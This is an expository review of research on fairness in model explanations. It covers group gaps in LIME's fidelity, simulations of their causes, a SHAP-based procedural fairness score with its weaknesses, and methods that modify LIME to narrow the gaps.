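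Even accurate explanations differed between groups in some ways. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained rejections from law school, it told 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white applicants that race and gender had played no part. Relabelling the non-white applicants as white reduced their share to 10%. These statements also took up space in explanations limited to 250 words. Explanations for non-white applicants mentioned about 15% of the less important features when the prompt disclosed their race, and 28% when it did not.

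## The 2024 simulations of what causes the gaps

Researchers can find the cause of a gap more easily in simulated data, where they can change one property and hold the rest fixed. Mhasawade and colleagues did this for LIME. Their largest gap, 27.6 percentage points, appeared when two groups followed different rules and a neural network did not receive group membership as an input. The other causes they tested produced gaps of about 4.5 points or less. However, their results on the Adult dataset were often the opposite, and they tested only one explanation method.

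### The invented population

Each simulation has 20,000 cases and four variables. A is the group, 0 or 1, with half the population in each. C is a feature unrelated to the group, L is a feature that depends on both A and C, and Y is the outcome. A causal graph draws an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects:

$$A \to L, \qquad C \to L, \qquad L \to Y, \qquad C \to Y$$

For a lender, A might be sex, C age, L debt and Y repayment. Sex affects debt, but it tells the lender nothing more about repayment once debt and age are known. In the experiments on sample size and covariate shift, the formulas are

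$$L = 0.7A + 0.3C + \text{noise}, \qquad i = 0.5C - 1.5L + 0.5$$

Y is 1 with probability 0.9 if i is at least zero and with probability 0.1 otherwise, so even a perfect model would be right only 90% of the time.

The team trained logistic regressions and neural networks with three hidden layers on 70% of the cases, with and without A as an input. They ran LIME on the remaining 30%, using 1,000 artificial inputs for each case. They turned off LIME's default binning, so each surrogate was a weighted sum of the features. With two groups, the mean fidelity gap is the difference between the groups in how often the surrogate and the model make the same decision.

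### Too few cases, missing cases and a missing feature

The first experiment cut group 0's share of the training data from 50% to as little as 5%. The second created covariate shift, in which a feature's distribution differs between training and use but its relationship to the outcome stays the same. It did this by removing group 0's training cases with L below a threshold, until the training data covered only 20% of L's range in the test data. The table gives the gaps at these extremes, in percentage points.

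| Model | 5% share of training | 20% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with A | 1.60 | 4.46 |
| Neural network without A | 0.19 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression with A | 0.52 | 2.20 |
| Logistic regression without A | 0.23 | 0.05 |

(The paper's detailed results assign the 1.60 to logistic regression and the 0.52 to the network, but its summary assigns the peak to the network. The summary is probably right, because only then do both gaps fall as the group's share rises, which is the trend the paper describes.)

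Both problems mainly affected models that received A. Because the two groups follow the same rule, a model without A can apply what it learns from group 1 to group 0. A model with A can instead fit a chance pattern in a few cases as if it were an effect of group membership.

Covariate shift makes this mistake more likely. Suppose the only women in a bank's records have large debts, and most of them failed to repay. A model that receives sex as an input may then learn that being a woman predicts default. Removing cases also makes the group smaller, but the first experiment suggests that size alone matters little. Much of the gap had disappeared once the overlap reached about 60%.

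To test the effect of an omitted variable, the team left C out of the model's inputs and raised C's direct effect on the outcome from 0 to 1.5. At 1.5, the neural network's gap was 1.55 points without C and 0.09 with it. Logistic regression's gap was below 0.1 with or without C.

One possible reason is that group membership becomes informative when C is missing. Members of group 1 tend to have higher L, so of two people with the same L, the one from group 1 probably has the lower C. A flexible model can use this to treat the groups differently, even though membership has no direct effect on the outcome.

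Many of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The test set has about 3,000 cases per group, so if LIME agrees with the model 95% of the time, the standard error of the gap is about 0.6 points. Two of the experiments start from the same setting, with equal groups and nothing missing, yet the gap for logistic regression without A was 0.21 points in one and 0.08 in the other. The 4.5-point gap is well beyond what chance would explain, but the gaps of about 1.6 points are less certain.

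### Different rules for each group

Concept shift means that the relationship between the features and the outcome differs between groups. A long time in one job might predict repayment among men but default among women. Mhasawade and colleagues gave L a different weight in each group:

$$i = \begin{cases} 0.5C + 0.5L - 0.2 & \text{in group 1} \\ 0.5C + (\beta - 1)L - 0.2 & \text{in group 0} \end{cases}$$

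They called the shift low when β was 1.5, moderate at 0.5 and high at −0.5. These values give L weights of 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 in group 0. The "low" setting has no concept shift because the two rules are identical.

| Model | Gap, moderate shift | Gap, high shift |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with A | 1.47 | 5.92 |
| Neural network without A | 3.70 | 27.63 |
| Logistic regression with A | 0.17 | 0.55 |
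| Logistic regression without A | 0.09 | 0.04 |

This time the network that did not receive A has the largest gap. A network can still learn two rules without A, because the other features reveal the group. The team reduced the noise in L for this experiment, so L − 0.3C is usually close to 0 in group 0 and close to 0.7 in group 1.

LIME's surrogate cannot reproduce two such rules with one straight line. Take three people with C = 0 under the high shift:

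| L | Group | i | Decision of an accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | −0.20 | No |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.15 | Yes |

As L rises, the decision goes from yes to no and back to yes. A straight line can cross the cutoff only once, so it must misclassify at least one of these people. The crossing point determines which group has more errors.

If A is an input, the surrogate can add a constant for group 1. The sum 0.4 − L + A, with a cutoff of 0.5, classifies all three people correctly. But a high L still lowers the sum for members of group 1, when it should raise it. This may be why including A reduced the gap to 5.9 points without removing it.

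LIME fits a separate line around each person, so a narrow enough neighbourhood would contain only one rule. Mhasawade and colleagues acknowledge that the neighbourhood's width can affect the explanations, but they did not test different widths.

Logistic regression, by contrast, has only one weight for L when A is left out, so it cannot learn both rules and LIME can approximate it almost perfectly. The difference in the model's accuracy between the groups grew with the shift, but the fidelity gap stayed near zero because LIME's explanations were accurate for both groups.

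The size of the 27.6-point gap may also be partly due to a growing difference in how often the two groups receive positive decisions. If the noise in L has a standard deviation of 0.1, a perfect model would give positive decisions to 59% of group 1 at every setting, but to 38% of group 0 under the low shift and 10% under the high one. Such a difference can create a gap in accuracy by itself, as it probably did on Adult in the 2022 audit. The team reports, without giving figures, similar behaviour for AUROC and mean error, which suggests that unequal decision rates are not the whole explanation.

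### The check on Adult

The team repeated the experiments on Adult, with weekly working hours in place of L and nationality in place of C. They used "disadvantaged" for the group whose incomes the models predicted less accurately, which reversed the usual label and made men the disadvantaged group (about 78% accuracy, compared with 91% for women). Women in Adult are less likely to have high incomes, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone is right more often about women.

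For concept shift, the team trained the models on equal numbers of men and women and measured LIME's mean gap between the sexes, in percentage points:

| Model | With sex as an input | Without sex |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| Neural network | 7.8 | 6.7 |

The maximum gap from average was about one third of the mean gap in every case. By the same arithmetic as in the 2022 audit, this means the better-served group makes up about a third of the people. Men are the larger group, so LIME was less accurate for them.

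The team could not vary concept shift in real data, so they could not establish that it caused these gaps. Their evidence of concept shift in the Adult dataset is a test of whether working hours relate to income differently for men and women. The result met a lenient threshold of p ≤ 0.1, which even a small difference can meet in a dataset of almost 49,000 people. The models also predict high incomes at different rates for men and women, which could produce a gap without any concept shift.

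Several results contradict the simulations:

- Including sex widened the network's gap by 1.1 points, whereas including A under the high concept shift narrowed it by almost 22.
- Leaving out nationality narrowed the network's gap from 8.3 to 7.0 points, whereas leaving out C widened it.
- Removing men with long working hours from the training data narrowed the gap for the network that received sex. Its maximum gap from average was 0.5 points at 20% overlap and 2.9 at full overlap.

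Mhasawade and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because sex is directly part of Adult's causal graph and the relationships are non-linear. From the simulations, they conclude that a model should include the protected attribute only when it directly affects the outcome. They believe Adult meets this condition, but its results are mixed. At 20% overlap, the network's maximum gap from average was 0.5 points with sex as an input and 4.6 without it, which supports the advice. They also report larger gaps in the sample-size experiment when sex was left out. In the concept-shift comparison, however, including sex made the gaps larger for both kinds of model.

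The reported 95% intervals make the Adult results look more certain than they are. For the network without sex as an input, the interval runs from 6.6 to 6.8 points. Sampling error alone would give an interval about 1.5 points wide, given 95% fidelity and a test set of roughly 4,900 women and 9,800 men. The published intervals probably reflect only variation between random seeds, like the spread reported in the 2022 audit.

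### Data, model or method

Mhasawade and colleagues conclude that explanation gaps can depend on the data and the model, and recommend better data and models that can capture the data's complexity. Dhaini and colleagues attribute the gaps they found mainly to the explanation methods, because the gaps persisted in models trained from scratch on balanced text. Popoola and Sheppard describe a mismatch between the explanation method and the model. They argue that LIME is less faithful for a minority group whose members lie near a curved part of the model's decision boundary, and that this is a structural limit of explaining a model from outside.

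The simulations fit the third account best. Under the high concept shift, the same data and version of LIME produced a gap of 27.6 points for a neural network and almost none for a logistic regression, so the model matters. But the network's gap also depends on LIME's linear approximation, since SHAP with all the features would have had no fidelity gap on the same network. The gap required both a model with curved or separate rules and a surrogate that could not reproduce them.

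Results on Adult also suggest that the size of the gap depends on details of the set-up. Balagopalan and colleagues found a LIME gap of 19.1 points for a neural network trained on equal numbers of men and women without sex as an input. The comparable figure in the 2024 study is 6.7 points. The teams used different networks and may have used different LIME settings, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from LIME.

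The 2024 study used only LIME, so it could not have shown that the choice of method is unimportant. Its simulations all had two features, a single step in the outcome's probability, and no hidden common causes of group membership and outcome. Mhasawade and colleagues call for similar tests of SHAP and for benchmark datasets with known causal graphs.

### An experiment to separate the causes

A better test would vary the model and the method independently. Researchers could write the model by hand as a formula, which removes the randomness of training and lets them calculate the correct attributions. They could then compare three cases:

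| Model's rule | Groups' features | What a gap would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both groups | Same distribution | Noise or a fault in the test |
| Same for both groups | Different distributions | The method does worse on feature values that are commoner in one group |
| Different for each group | Same distribution | The method describes one group's rule less well |

Each case would need to be tested with several explanation methods, including LIME with both narrow and wide neighbourhoods. Comparing the results would help show whether a gap depends on the method or comes from something in the model or data that is hard to explain with any of them. Replacing the formula with trained networks would then show how much training adds to the gap.

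With real data, researchers can run a more limited version by changing a person's group label and leaving everything else alone. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* did this with explanations written by language models. In one comparison, relabelling young employees as older barely changed the explanations' accuracy, from 34% to 32%. When both groups had the same label, explanations were 68% accurate for employees who really were older and 31% accurate for young employees. The employees' other characteristics therefore caused the gap, not the label.

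Fidelity alone would not be enough to judge the results. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on one model while changing only how one numerical feature was represented. LIME's attributions changed, but the fidelity of its surrogates, measured as the share of variation in the model's output that they reproduced, stayed almost constant. Comparing each attribution with the one calculated from the formula would detect such a change.

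## A measure of whether a model reasons alike for different groups

Researchers can also use attributions to test whether a model reasons alike about similar people from different groups. Wang and colleagues do this with a score called GPF<sub>FAE</sub>, short for group procedural fairness based on feature attribution explanations. On nine datasets, the score clearly separated models built to be fair from models built to be biased, but these were extreme cases. The score can miss bias that works through a feature such as postcode, and a model owner who wants to hide bias can defeat it.

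### Asking people which features are fair

Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is reached rather than its outcome. Popoola and Sheppard trace the idea to the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, whose work in the 1970s helped establish that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily if they think the process was fair. In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls described pure procedural justice, in which a just process makes its outcome just, even if there is no independent standard for what the outcome should be.

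In 2018, Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, applied the idea to machine learning by asking people which features a model may use. They chose two tasks: predicting reoffending from the COMPAS data, and predicting whether a person stopped by New York police was carrying an illegal weapon. For each task, 200 online workers in the United States judged every feature. The score for a set of features F is the share of people who consider all of them fair:

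$$\text{process fairness}(F) = \frac{\bigl|\bigcap_{f \in F} U_f\bigr|}{|U|}$$

Here U is everyone in the survey and U<sub>f</sub> is the people who accept feature f. Adding a feature can never raise the score, because only people who accept every feature count towards it. Suppose that out of ten people, nine accept income, eight accept debt and five accept postcode. If the objectors are all different people, only two people accept all three features and the score is 0.2. If the objectors overlap as much as possible, five people accept all three and the score is 0.5.

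The workers also said whether they would accept a feature if it made the predictions more accurate, and whether they would if it caused more false predictions of high risk for one group. Two other versions of the score use these answers when the feature actually has that effect. People may object to a feature because nobody chooses it (as with age), because it is private or hard to measure reliably, or because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

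Wang and colleagues object that such surveys are expensive and that the answers may vary between populations. Their main objection is that the score depends only on which features go into the model, not on how the model uses them. A model can receive race as an input and still treat people of different races alike.

The newer measure has the opposite weakness. A model that counted everyone's private medical history against them would pass, as long as it did so equally for both groups. The older score would detect this problem, because many people would object to the use of medical history.

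### Comparing the attributions of similar people

Wang and colleagues define individual procedural fairness as similar decision processes for similar people. If Φ(x) represents the model's decision process for person x, d<sub>x</sub> the distance between two people and d<sub>Φ</sub> the distance between two decision processes, then

$$d_\Phi\bigl(\Phi(x_i), \Phi(x_j)\bigr) \approx 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad d_x(x_i, x_j) \approx 0$$

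Group procedural fairness is the same condition, but only for pairs in which the two people belong to different groups. The researchers measured only the group version, using each person's list of SHAP scores as Φ. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick 50 people at random from the first group and find the most similar person in the second group for each. Then pick 50 people from the second group and match them in the other direction. This gives 100 pairs.
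2. Calculate SHAP scores for everyone in the pairs.
3. Measure the distance between the two groups' sets of scores.
4. Shuffle the group labels many times and recalculate the distance. The final score is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

A score of 0.05 or less counts as procedural bias, and a score near 1 means that the test found no sign of it.

The distance in step 3 is the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard way to compare two sets of points. It uses a kernel k, a function that equals 1 for two identical lists and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For n lists e from one group and n lists e′ from the other, it is

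$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(e_i,e_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(e'_i,e'_j) - \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(e_i,e'_j)$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the last is twice the average similarity between the groups. If the lists are as similar across groups as within them, the distance is zero. The distance can also detect differences in spread or shape, which a comparison of averages would miss.

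### Four pairs of applicants

Suppose a bank's model uses only debt and sex, and an auditor matches four men with four women who all owe the same amount. Each person's attribution for debt is −0.10. The attribution for sex is +0.05 for the men and −0.05 for the women.

If the kernel is exp(−10d), where d is the sum of the absolute differences between two lists, the average similarity within each group is 1, because all its lists are identical. Between the groups, d is 0.10, so the similarity is 0.37. The squared distance between the groups is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.37, or 1.26.

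There are 70 ways to divide eight people into two sets of four. Only two separate the men from the women completely, and every other division gives a smaller distance. The score is therefore 2/70, or 0.029, and the auditor concludes that the model is biased. If sex had no effect, all eight lists would match, every division would give a distance of zero and the score would be 1.

Now suppose the only change is that the pairs have different debts, with attributions of +0.10, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.10. The squared distance between men and women falls to 0.66. Separating the two low-debt pairs from the two high-debt pairs gives a larger distance, 0.77. At least four of the 70 divisions therefore match or exceed the real distance, so the score is at least 0.057 and the model passes, even though the effect of sex is unchanged.

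The test misses the bias because it ignores who was matched with whom. Shuffling the labels only within pairs would keep the debts balanced, and with 100 pairs it would easily reveal the effect of sex. Ignoring the pairs can even hide a difference completely. If two men have the lists P and Q and the women matched with them have Q and P, the distance is zero, even though the man and woman in each pair received different reasons.

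A larger sample makes the test more sensitive. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of pairs from 10 to 500, the measure became reliable at detecting the biased models only as the number rose. They chose 100 to balance reliability against computing time. Because the score depends on both the sample size and the amount of bias, it is a poor basis for comparing audits with different sample sizes. The maximum mean discrepancy would better indicate the size of the difference.

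The direction of the score can also cause confusion. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists lower values of the measure as fairer, which is true of the distance but not of the published score.

### Who counts as similar

The matching uses the straight-line distance between people's features, after replacing categories with numbers and putting all features on a common scale. Numbering the categories makes some similarities arbitrary. For example, if the software numbers occupations alphabetically, an accountant is closer to a bricklayer than to a tax adviser.

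A more serious problem is that the matching includes features that stand in for group membership. Suppose a bank lowers the score of every applicant from a district where 80% of residents belong to a minority. The auditor will tend to match minority applicants from the district with non-minority applicants from the same district, who get the same penalty, so their attributions agree and the model passes.

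The measure did detect a stand-in feature in the researchers' synthetic data, but that feature was close to 1 for one group and close to 0 for the other. Almost no one in one group had a close match on it in the other, so its values still differed within the pairs. The measure is therefore best at detecting features that separate the groups almost completely.

Popoola and Sheppard warn that matching may be confounded. Their own definition compares people only on features relevant to the task and leaves out the protected attribute and its proxies. An auditor who uses it must decide which features are legitimate grounds for a decision, a question close to the one Grgić-Hlača and colleagues put to the public.

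Sometimes an auditor has no similar person from another group to use as a comparison. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, imagine a country where only women may take three months of parental leave. If an employer refuses a bonus to a woman who has taken this leave, no man has the same record. They propose calling a decision unfair if every reason sufficient for it, in its most general form, involves a protected attribute. If the employer gives bonuses only to men, "she took the leave" is enough to predict the refusal, but "she is a woman" covers more cases and replaces it, so the decision counts as unfair without a comparison to a similar man.

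A measure called EDiff also avoids matching, by changing a person's recorded sex and comparing the explanations before and after. Popoola and Sheppard point out that this may not represent a real change of sex if features that depend on sex stay the same. In the example above, the changed record would describe a man on a type of leave that men cannot take. EDiff also finds no difference if the model never receives sex as an input, however the model uses postcode or occupation.

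Wang and colleagues acknowledge that good matches are scarce in small datasets. The German Credit test set had only 200 people, and a model built to be fair scored just 0.525. Matching from all 1,000 borrowers reduced the average distance within pairs from 2.77 to 2.33 and raised the score to 0.708. On Dutch census data, the score levelled off once there were about 1,200 people to choose from, and the researchers recommend at least 1,000.

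For smaller datasets, the researchers suggest generating artificial matches. The software estimates how features are distributed in the other group, draws between 100 and 2,000 artificial people from that distribution and keeps the one closest to the person who needs a match. This improved the results on German Credit, but they prefer real people wherever there are enough, because artificial ones can introduce errors. Neither remedy corrects German Credit's unreliable record of the borrowers' sex.

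### Tests on nine datasets

Wang and colleagues tested the measure on a synthetic dataset of 10,000 cases and eight real ones. Race was the protected attribute in COMPAS and LSAC, marital status in Bank Marketing and sex in the other five. For each dataset, they built one small neural network that should be fair and one that should be biased. The table gives averages over ten runs, with demographic parity gaps in percentage points.

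| Dataset | Score, fair model | Outcome gap, fair model | Score, biased model | Outcome gap, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.943 | 7.9 | 0.012 | 18.0 |
| Dutch | 1.000 | 14.0 | 0.000 | 35.5 |
| LSAC | 0.990 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 26.7 |
| COMPAS | 1.000 | 18.2 | 0.001 | 36.7 |
| German Credit | 0.525 | 4.7 | 0.000 | 11.7 |
| KDD (US census) | 1.000 | 1.8 | 0.000 | 10.4 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.994 | 1.3 | 0.001 | 15.0 |
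| Default (credit cards) | 0.993 | 2.2 | 0.000 | 12.6 |
| Synthetic | 1.000 | 1.5 | 0.000 | 25.1 |

The measure separated the fair models from the biased ones completely, but the way the team built the models made this likely. The fair models received only features with little correlation to the protected attribute. This relies on the older assumption that fair features make a fair process, which the researchers reject elsewhere in the paper. The team selected biased models whose SHAP scores for the protected attribute pointed in opposite directions for the two groups, which is the same evidence the measure uses. On four datasets they first resampled the data to increase its bias, and on COMPAS and LSAC they trained the networks to widen the outcome gap.

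Scores near 1 are also higher than an ordinary significance test would give on average. If two independent samples come from the same distribution, the p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. The fair models scored higher because matched people resemble each other more than random people do, so almost every shuffle increases the distance. The score of 0.525 on German Credit is about what an auditor would get without matching.

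In a second experiment, the researchers tested intermediate cases by setting the weight on the protected attribute in logistic regressions by hand and raising it from zero in 50 steps. On every dataset, the score fell as the weight grew, although on German Credit it started below 0.60 and varied widely between runs.

They repeated this experiment with gradient × input and integrated gradients in place of SHAP. The scores from the three methods had correlations close to 1, and the gradient methods took about a quarter of a second on average, compared with 85 seconds for SHAP. But logistic regression is an easy test of agreement, because it only applies an S-shaped curve to a weighted sum of features. For the sum itself, all three methods give each feature's weight times the person's value, if the features average zero and integrated gradients use a baseline of zero.

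The methods could disagree more on neural networks, but the researchers did not compare them there. Popoola and Sheppard report results from a related test that compares how stable explanations are in each group. On recidivism data, SHAP alone showed no difference between the groups (p = 0.96), but the average of SHAP and LIME showed a clear one (p = 0.002).

### Equal reasoning with unequal outcomes

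An ordinary network trained on COMPAS, with race among its inputs, scored 0.619 on this measure. Its SHAP scores for race did not clearly favor either group, yet its demographic parity gap was 23.9 points. Wang and colleagues offer this as a counterexample to the older definition, because the model uses a sensitive feature as an input without reasoning differently about the groups.

The result shows that the two definitions measure different things, but it does not prove that the process was fair. A score above 0.05 means only that the test did not detect a difference with 100 pairs. Matching also treats two defendants with the same number of recorded offences as similar, so a model that applies one rule to everyone can still reproduce any police bias in the records.

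In the main tests, too, equal reasoning and equal outcomes did not always occur together. The researchers counted an outcome gap of 10 points or more as unfair. The supposedly fair models for Dutch and COMPAS exceeded that threshold, while the biased models for Adult and German Credit stayed below it in both equal opportunity and equalised odds.

In a follow-up paper, *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained networks using three standard methods for equalising outcomes. The demographic parity gaps shrank, but the procedural scores stayed near zero on most datasets. On COMPAS and LSAC, the new networks failed the procedural test that the ordinary networks had passed. SHAP showed that they failed because they now favoured the disadvantaged group, which offset the advantage that the data gave to the other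 group.

Logistic regressions with hand-set weights showed the same pattern. As the weight increasingly favoured the disadvantaged group, the outcome gap shrank and then grew again, while the procedural score fell throughout. A fairer process does not always produce fairer outcomes either. Training networks to give similar people similar attributions reduced the average outcome gap across seven datasets from 19.1 to 12.2 points, but on COMPAS the gap rose from 23.9 to 26.1.

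The measure defines compensating a disadvantaged group as unfair, although whether it is unfair is a moral question. A bank that raised women's scores to correct for biased records would fail the test. Wang and colleagues prefer to remove bias from the data and from the model's reasoning separately, so that neither has to offset the other. This requires identifying the bias in the data, which is difficult when the true outcomes are unknown.

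### Finding the responsible features

When a model fails, Wang and colleagues repeat the comparison for one feature at a time. They calculate the maximum mean discrepancy from the matched people's attributions for that feature, then shuffle the labels to get a p-value. They count any feature with a p-value of 0.05 or less as a source of the bias.

In the synthetic data, the method picked out only the protected attribute and its proxy on every run. On Default, it picked out only sex every time. On Adult, it always found sex and "relationship", a feature whose values include "husband" and "wife", but it found working hours and race only on some runs. On KDD, it found an average of 5.5 of the 36 features, with a standard deviation of 2.7. Testing 36 features separately at the 0.05 level could produce up to about two false positives per run. Only the synthetic data has a known answer to check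 the results against.

The researchers then tried two repairs. The first removes the responsible features and trains a new model. The second keeps the existing model and adjusts it with a penalty on its sensitivity to those features. If L is the model's usual training loss, B the set of responsible features and m the number of people in the training data, the new loss is

$$L' = L + \alpha \sum_{k \in B} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_k^{(i)}}\right|$$

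The penalty is large when small changes in a responsible feature would change the loss. A small α has little effect and a very large one severely reduces the model's accuracy, so the team set α to 15.

| | Remove and retrain | Adjust the existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of accuracy, nine datasets | 0.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Largest loss, real data | 1.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Loss on synthetic data | 2.0 points | 5.5 points |
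| Average time | 3.5 seconds | 25 seconds |

Both repairs raised the procedural scores substantially and also reduced outcome gaps. Retraining was faster and lost less accuracy. The argument for adjusting the model is that it preserves more of the original decision logic, which might matter to a company that has already tested and approved the model. The evidence for this is a two-dimensional picture of the decision boundaries on one dataset, Default.

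### Fair or merely concealed

The second repair closely resembles a method of hiding bias. Wang and colleagues explain that it extends a 2020 technique by Dimanov and colleagues, who reduced a model's attributions for the protected attribute almost to zero and found that its outcomes were still unfair. Wang and colleagues say the earlier technique suppressed only the protected attribute, so other features could replace it, while theirs suppresses every feature that the test identifies.

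This makes concealment less likely but does not rule it out. The penalty acts on the slope of the loss at each person's actual data, and sex has only two values in these datasets. A network's output could be flat around both values and still jump between them. SHAP would often detect the jump, because it replaces one value with the other. The smaller outcome gaps also suggest that the repairs did more than change the explanations. But an auditor who saw only small gradients could not tell whether the model had stopped using sex.

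An easier way to deceive the auditor is to build a model that behaves well on SHAP's artificial inputs, since it can get a high score and still discriminate against real applicants. Popoola and Sheppard generalise this to any explanation method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, proposing that there can be a fair model and an unfair one with identical explanations. Their proof sketch relies on an unfair model that acts fairly on every input the auditor tries. They conclude that no such method can certify that a process is fair, and recommend inspecting the model's weights directly or using models that people can understand without a separate explanation.

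## Changing the explanation method to narrow the gaps

The repairs by Wang and colleagues change the model. A company may be unable or unwilling to do that, so other researchers have changed the explanation method instead. Dai and colleagues added a penalty to LIME, while Balagopalan and colleagues retrained their surrogates with more weight on neglected cases or groups. Retraining narrowed some of LIME's gaps, but the evidence is limited. Retraining mostly did not help tree surrogates.

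### A penalty for misstating the model's bias

In 2021, Dai and colleagues proposed a version of LIME that preserves fairness, meaning that the surrogate's demographic parity gap stays close to the model's. For each person x, it picks the surrogate g that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \lambda_1\,\Omega(g) + \lambda_2\,\bigl|DP(f) - DP(g)\bigr|$$

The first two terms are standard in LIME and measure the surrogate's error near person x and its complexity. The new term is the mismatch between the model's gap, DP(f), and the surrogate's, DP(g). Raising λ<sub>1</sub> gives simpler explanations that may fit less well. Raising λ<sub>2</sub> brings the surrogate's gap closer to the model's but can also worsen the fit.

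Because each person has a separate surrogate, Dai and colleagues suggest calculating both gaps among the artificial people that LIME generates around that person. But LIME's default sampler draws each feature separately, so the artificial women have the same incomes and postcodes, on average, as the artificial men. Any gap between them comes from the model's direct use of sex. If a bank discriminates by postcode instead, its model will show almost no gap among these artificial people, and the penalty will not make the explanation reveal the bias.

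The surrogate also needs a way to treat the groups differently. The earlier lender requires an income of 5 in group A and 7 in group B, and incomes are the same in both groups. A surrogate with a single threshold approves equal shares of the two groups, so the mismatch is 0.20 wherever the threshold lies, and λ<sub>2</sub> has no effect on the choice of threshold. A surrogate that includes group membership could copy both thresholds exactly. Dai and colleagues suggest that a shallow decision tree might also do better than LIME's linear model.

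Dai and colleagues tested the penalty on a neural network trained on COMPAS. They varied the number of artificial people per explanation and averaged the mismatch over everyone in the dataset. Using more artificial people reduces sampling noise, so any mismatch that remains comes from the surrogate. They reported the comparison with ordinary LIME only in a graph. They called the results promising but described the proposal as a "provocation" to start a discussion.

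Some improvement was likely, because the experiment measured the same mismatch that the penalty reduces. It is harder to know how much the penalty reduces fidelity, and Mhasawade and colleagues point out that the paper says little about this. Dai and colleagues also described, but did not test, a version for individuals, in which changing a person's group should change the explanation in line with the change in the model's output.

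### Matching the gap and equalising accuracy

Penalised LIME tries to reproduce the model's gap. Balagopalan and colleagues wanted surrogates that were equally accurate for each group, which is a different constraint. For yes-or-no decisions, let w be the share of a group that the surrogate wrongly approves and r the share that it wrongly refuses. By the signed-error theorem, the surrogate reproduces the model's gap if

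$$w_A - r_A = w_B - r_B$$

It is equally accurate for both groups if

$$w_A + r_A = w_B + r_B$$

Both equations hold only if the groups have the same rate of wrong approvals and the same rate of wrong refusals. The table shows three possible surrogates for the lender, whose own gap is 20 points. Each group has ten applicants, with incomes from 1 to 10.

| Surrogate | Its gap | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B |
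|---|---|---|---|
| Approves incomes of 6 or more in both groups | 0 points | 90% | 90% |
| Copies the lender in A, but in B approves an income of 6 and refuses 7 | 20 points | 100% | 80% |
| Approves 3 or more in A and 5 or more in B | 20 points | 80% | 80% |

The single threshold is equally accurate for both groups but shows none of the lender's bias. The surrogate that copies the lender in group A reveals the bias but is wrong about one in five people in group B. The surrogate with thresholds of 3 and 5 satisfies both constraints but is the least accurate overall. An auditor who wants to estimate the lender's bias needs the surrogate's gap to match the lender's, while a refused applicant needs a surrogate that is right about their case.

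### Just Train Twice

Evan Liu and colleagues introduced Just Train Twice in 2021 as a way to train models that work well for every group, without group labels in the training data. This suits LIME when the protected attribute is not among the inputs, because its artificial people then have no group. Balagopalan and colleagues applied it to each of LIME's surrogates in four steps:

1. Fit a linear surrogate around the person in the usual way.
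2. Turn the outputs of the surrogate and the black box into yes-or-no decisions, and find the set E of artificial people on whom they disagree.
3. Multiply the weights of the people in E by a number λ.
4. Fit the surrogate again.

With LIME's usual squared error, the second fit minimises

$$J(g) = \lambda \sum_{z \in E} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2 + \sum_{z \notin E} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

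Suppose LIME generates 100 artificial people around one of the lender's applicants, with eight from group A and two from group B at each income from 1 to 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, each person starts with a weight of 1, and the surrogate is the single threshold with the lowest total weight of errors. The second fit uses λ = 5.

| Threshold | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Weight of errors, first fit | Weight of errors, second fit |
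|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 4 | 20 |
| 6 | 90% | 90% | 10 | 18 |
| 7 | 80% | 100% | 16 | 16 |

The first fit sets the threshold at 5, which is wrong about four people in B. Giving those four people five times the weight moves the threshold to 7 in the second fit. The gap is still 20 points, but now group A gets the worse explanations, and overall accuracy has fallen from 96% to 84%. LIME's boundary would move more gradually because LIME minimises squared error, but no single threshold can be right for both groups. Balagopalan and colleagues guarded against overshooting by choosing the settings that maximised fidelity for the worst-served group. That step does require knowing which groups real people belong to.

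Fitting each surrogate only to neighbours from the person's own group would avoid the conflict, since it would recover the thresholds of 5 for A and 7 for B. But everyone in the neighbourhood would then belong to the same group, so group membership could not receive a score. The explanation would predict the decision correctly but hide the bias. A member of B who was refused with an income of 6 would read that the income was too low, but not that the lender approves members of A with the same income.

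In the experiment, Just Train Twice reduced LIME's AUROC gaps for neural networks on Adult, LSAC and MIMIC, but not on the recidivism data. In the main audit, the gaps had been 3.0 points on Adult, 6.6 on LSAC and 1.7 on MIMIC, but only 0.7 on the recidivism data, which left little to reduce. Just Train Twice made less difference for logistic regression, where LIME's gaps were already small. Overall fidelity did not change significantly.

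Gaps of 1 to 2 points remained in some cases, including the neural network on Adult. Balagopalan and colleagues took this to mean that the regions where the first surrogate made errors did not carry over to the test data. The published comparison uses AUROC, so it does not show whether the method narrowed LIME's much larger accuracy gap of 20.6 points on Adult.

Only the improvement on Adult was statistically significant, and only at the lenient 0.1 level. The test may have been unable to reach the usual 0.05 level, since the lowest possible two-sided p-value with five runs is 0.0625. But testing four datasets also made a false positive more likely. If the method had no effect and the datasets were independent, at least one would reach 0.0625 about 23% of the time.

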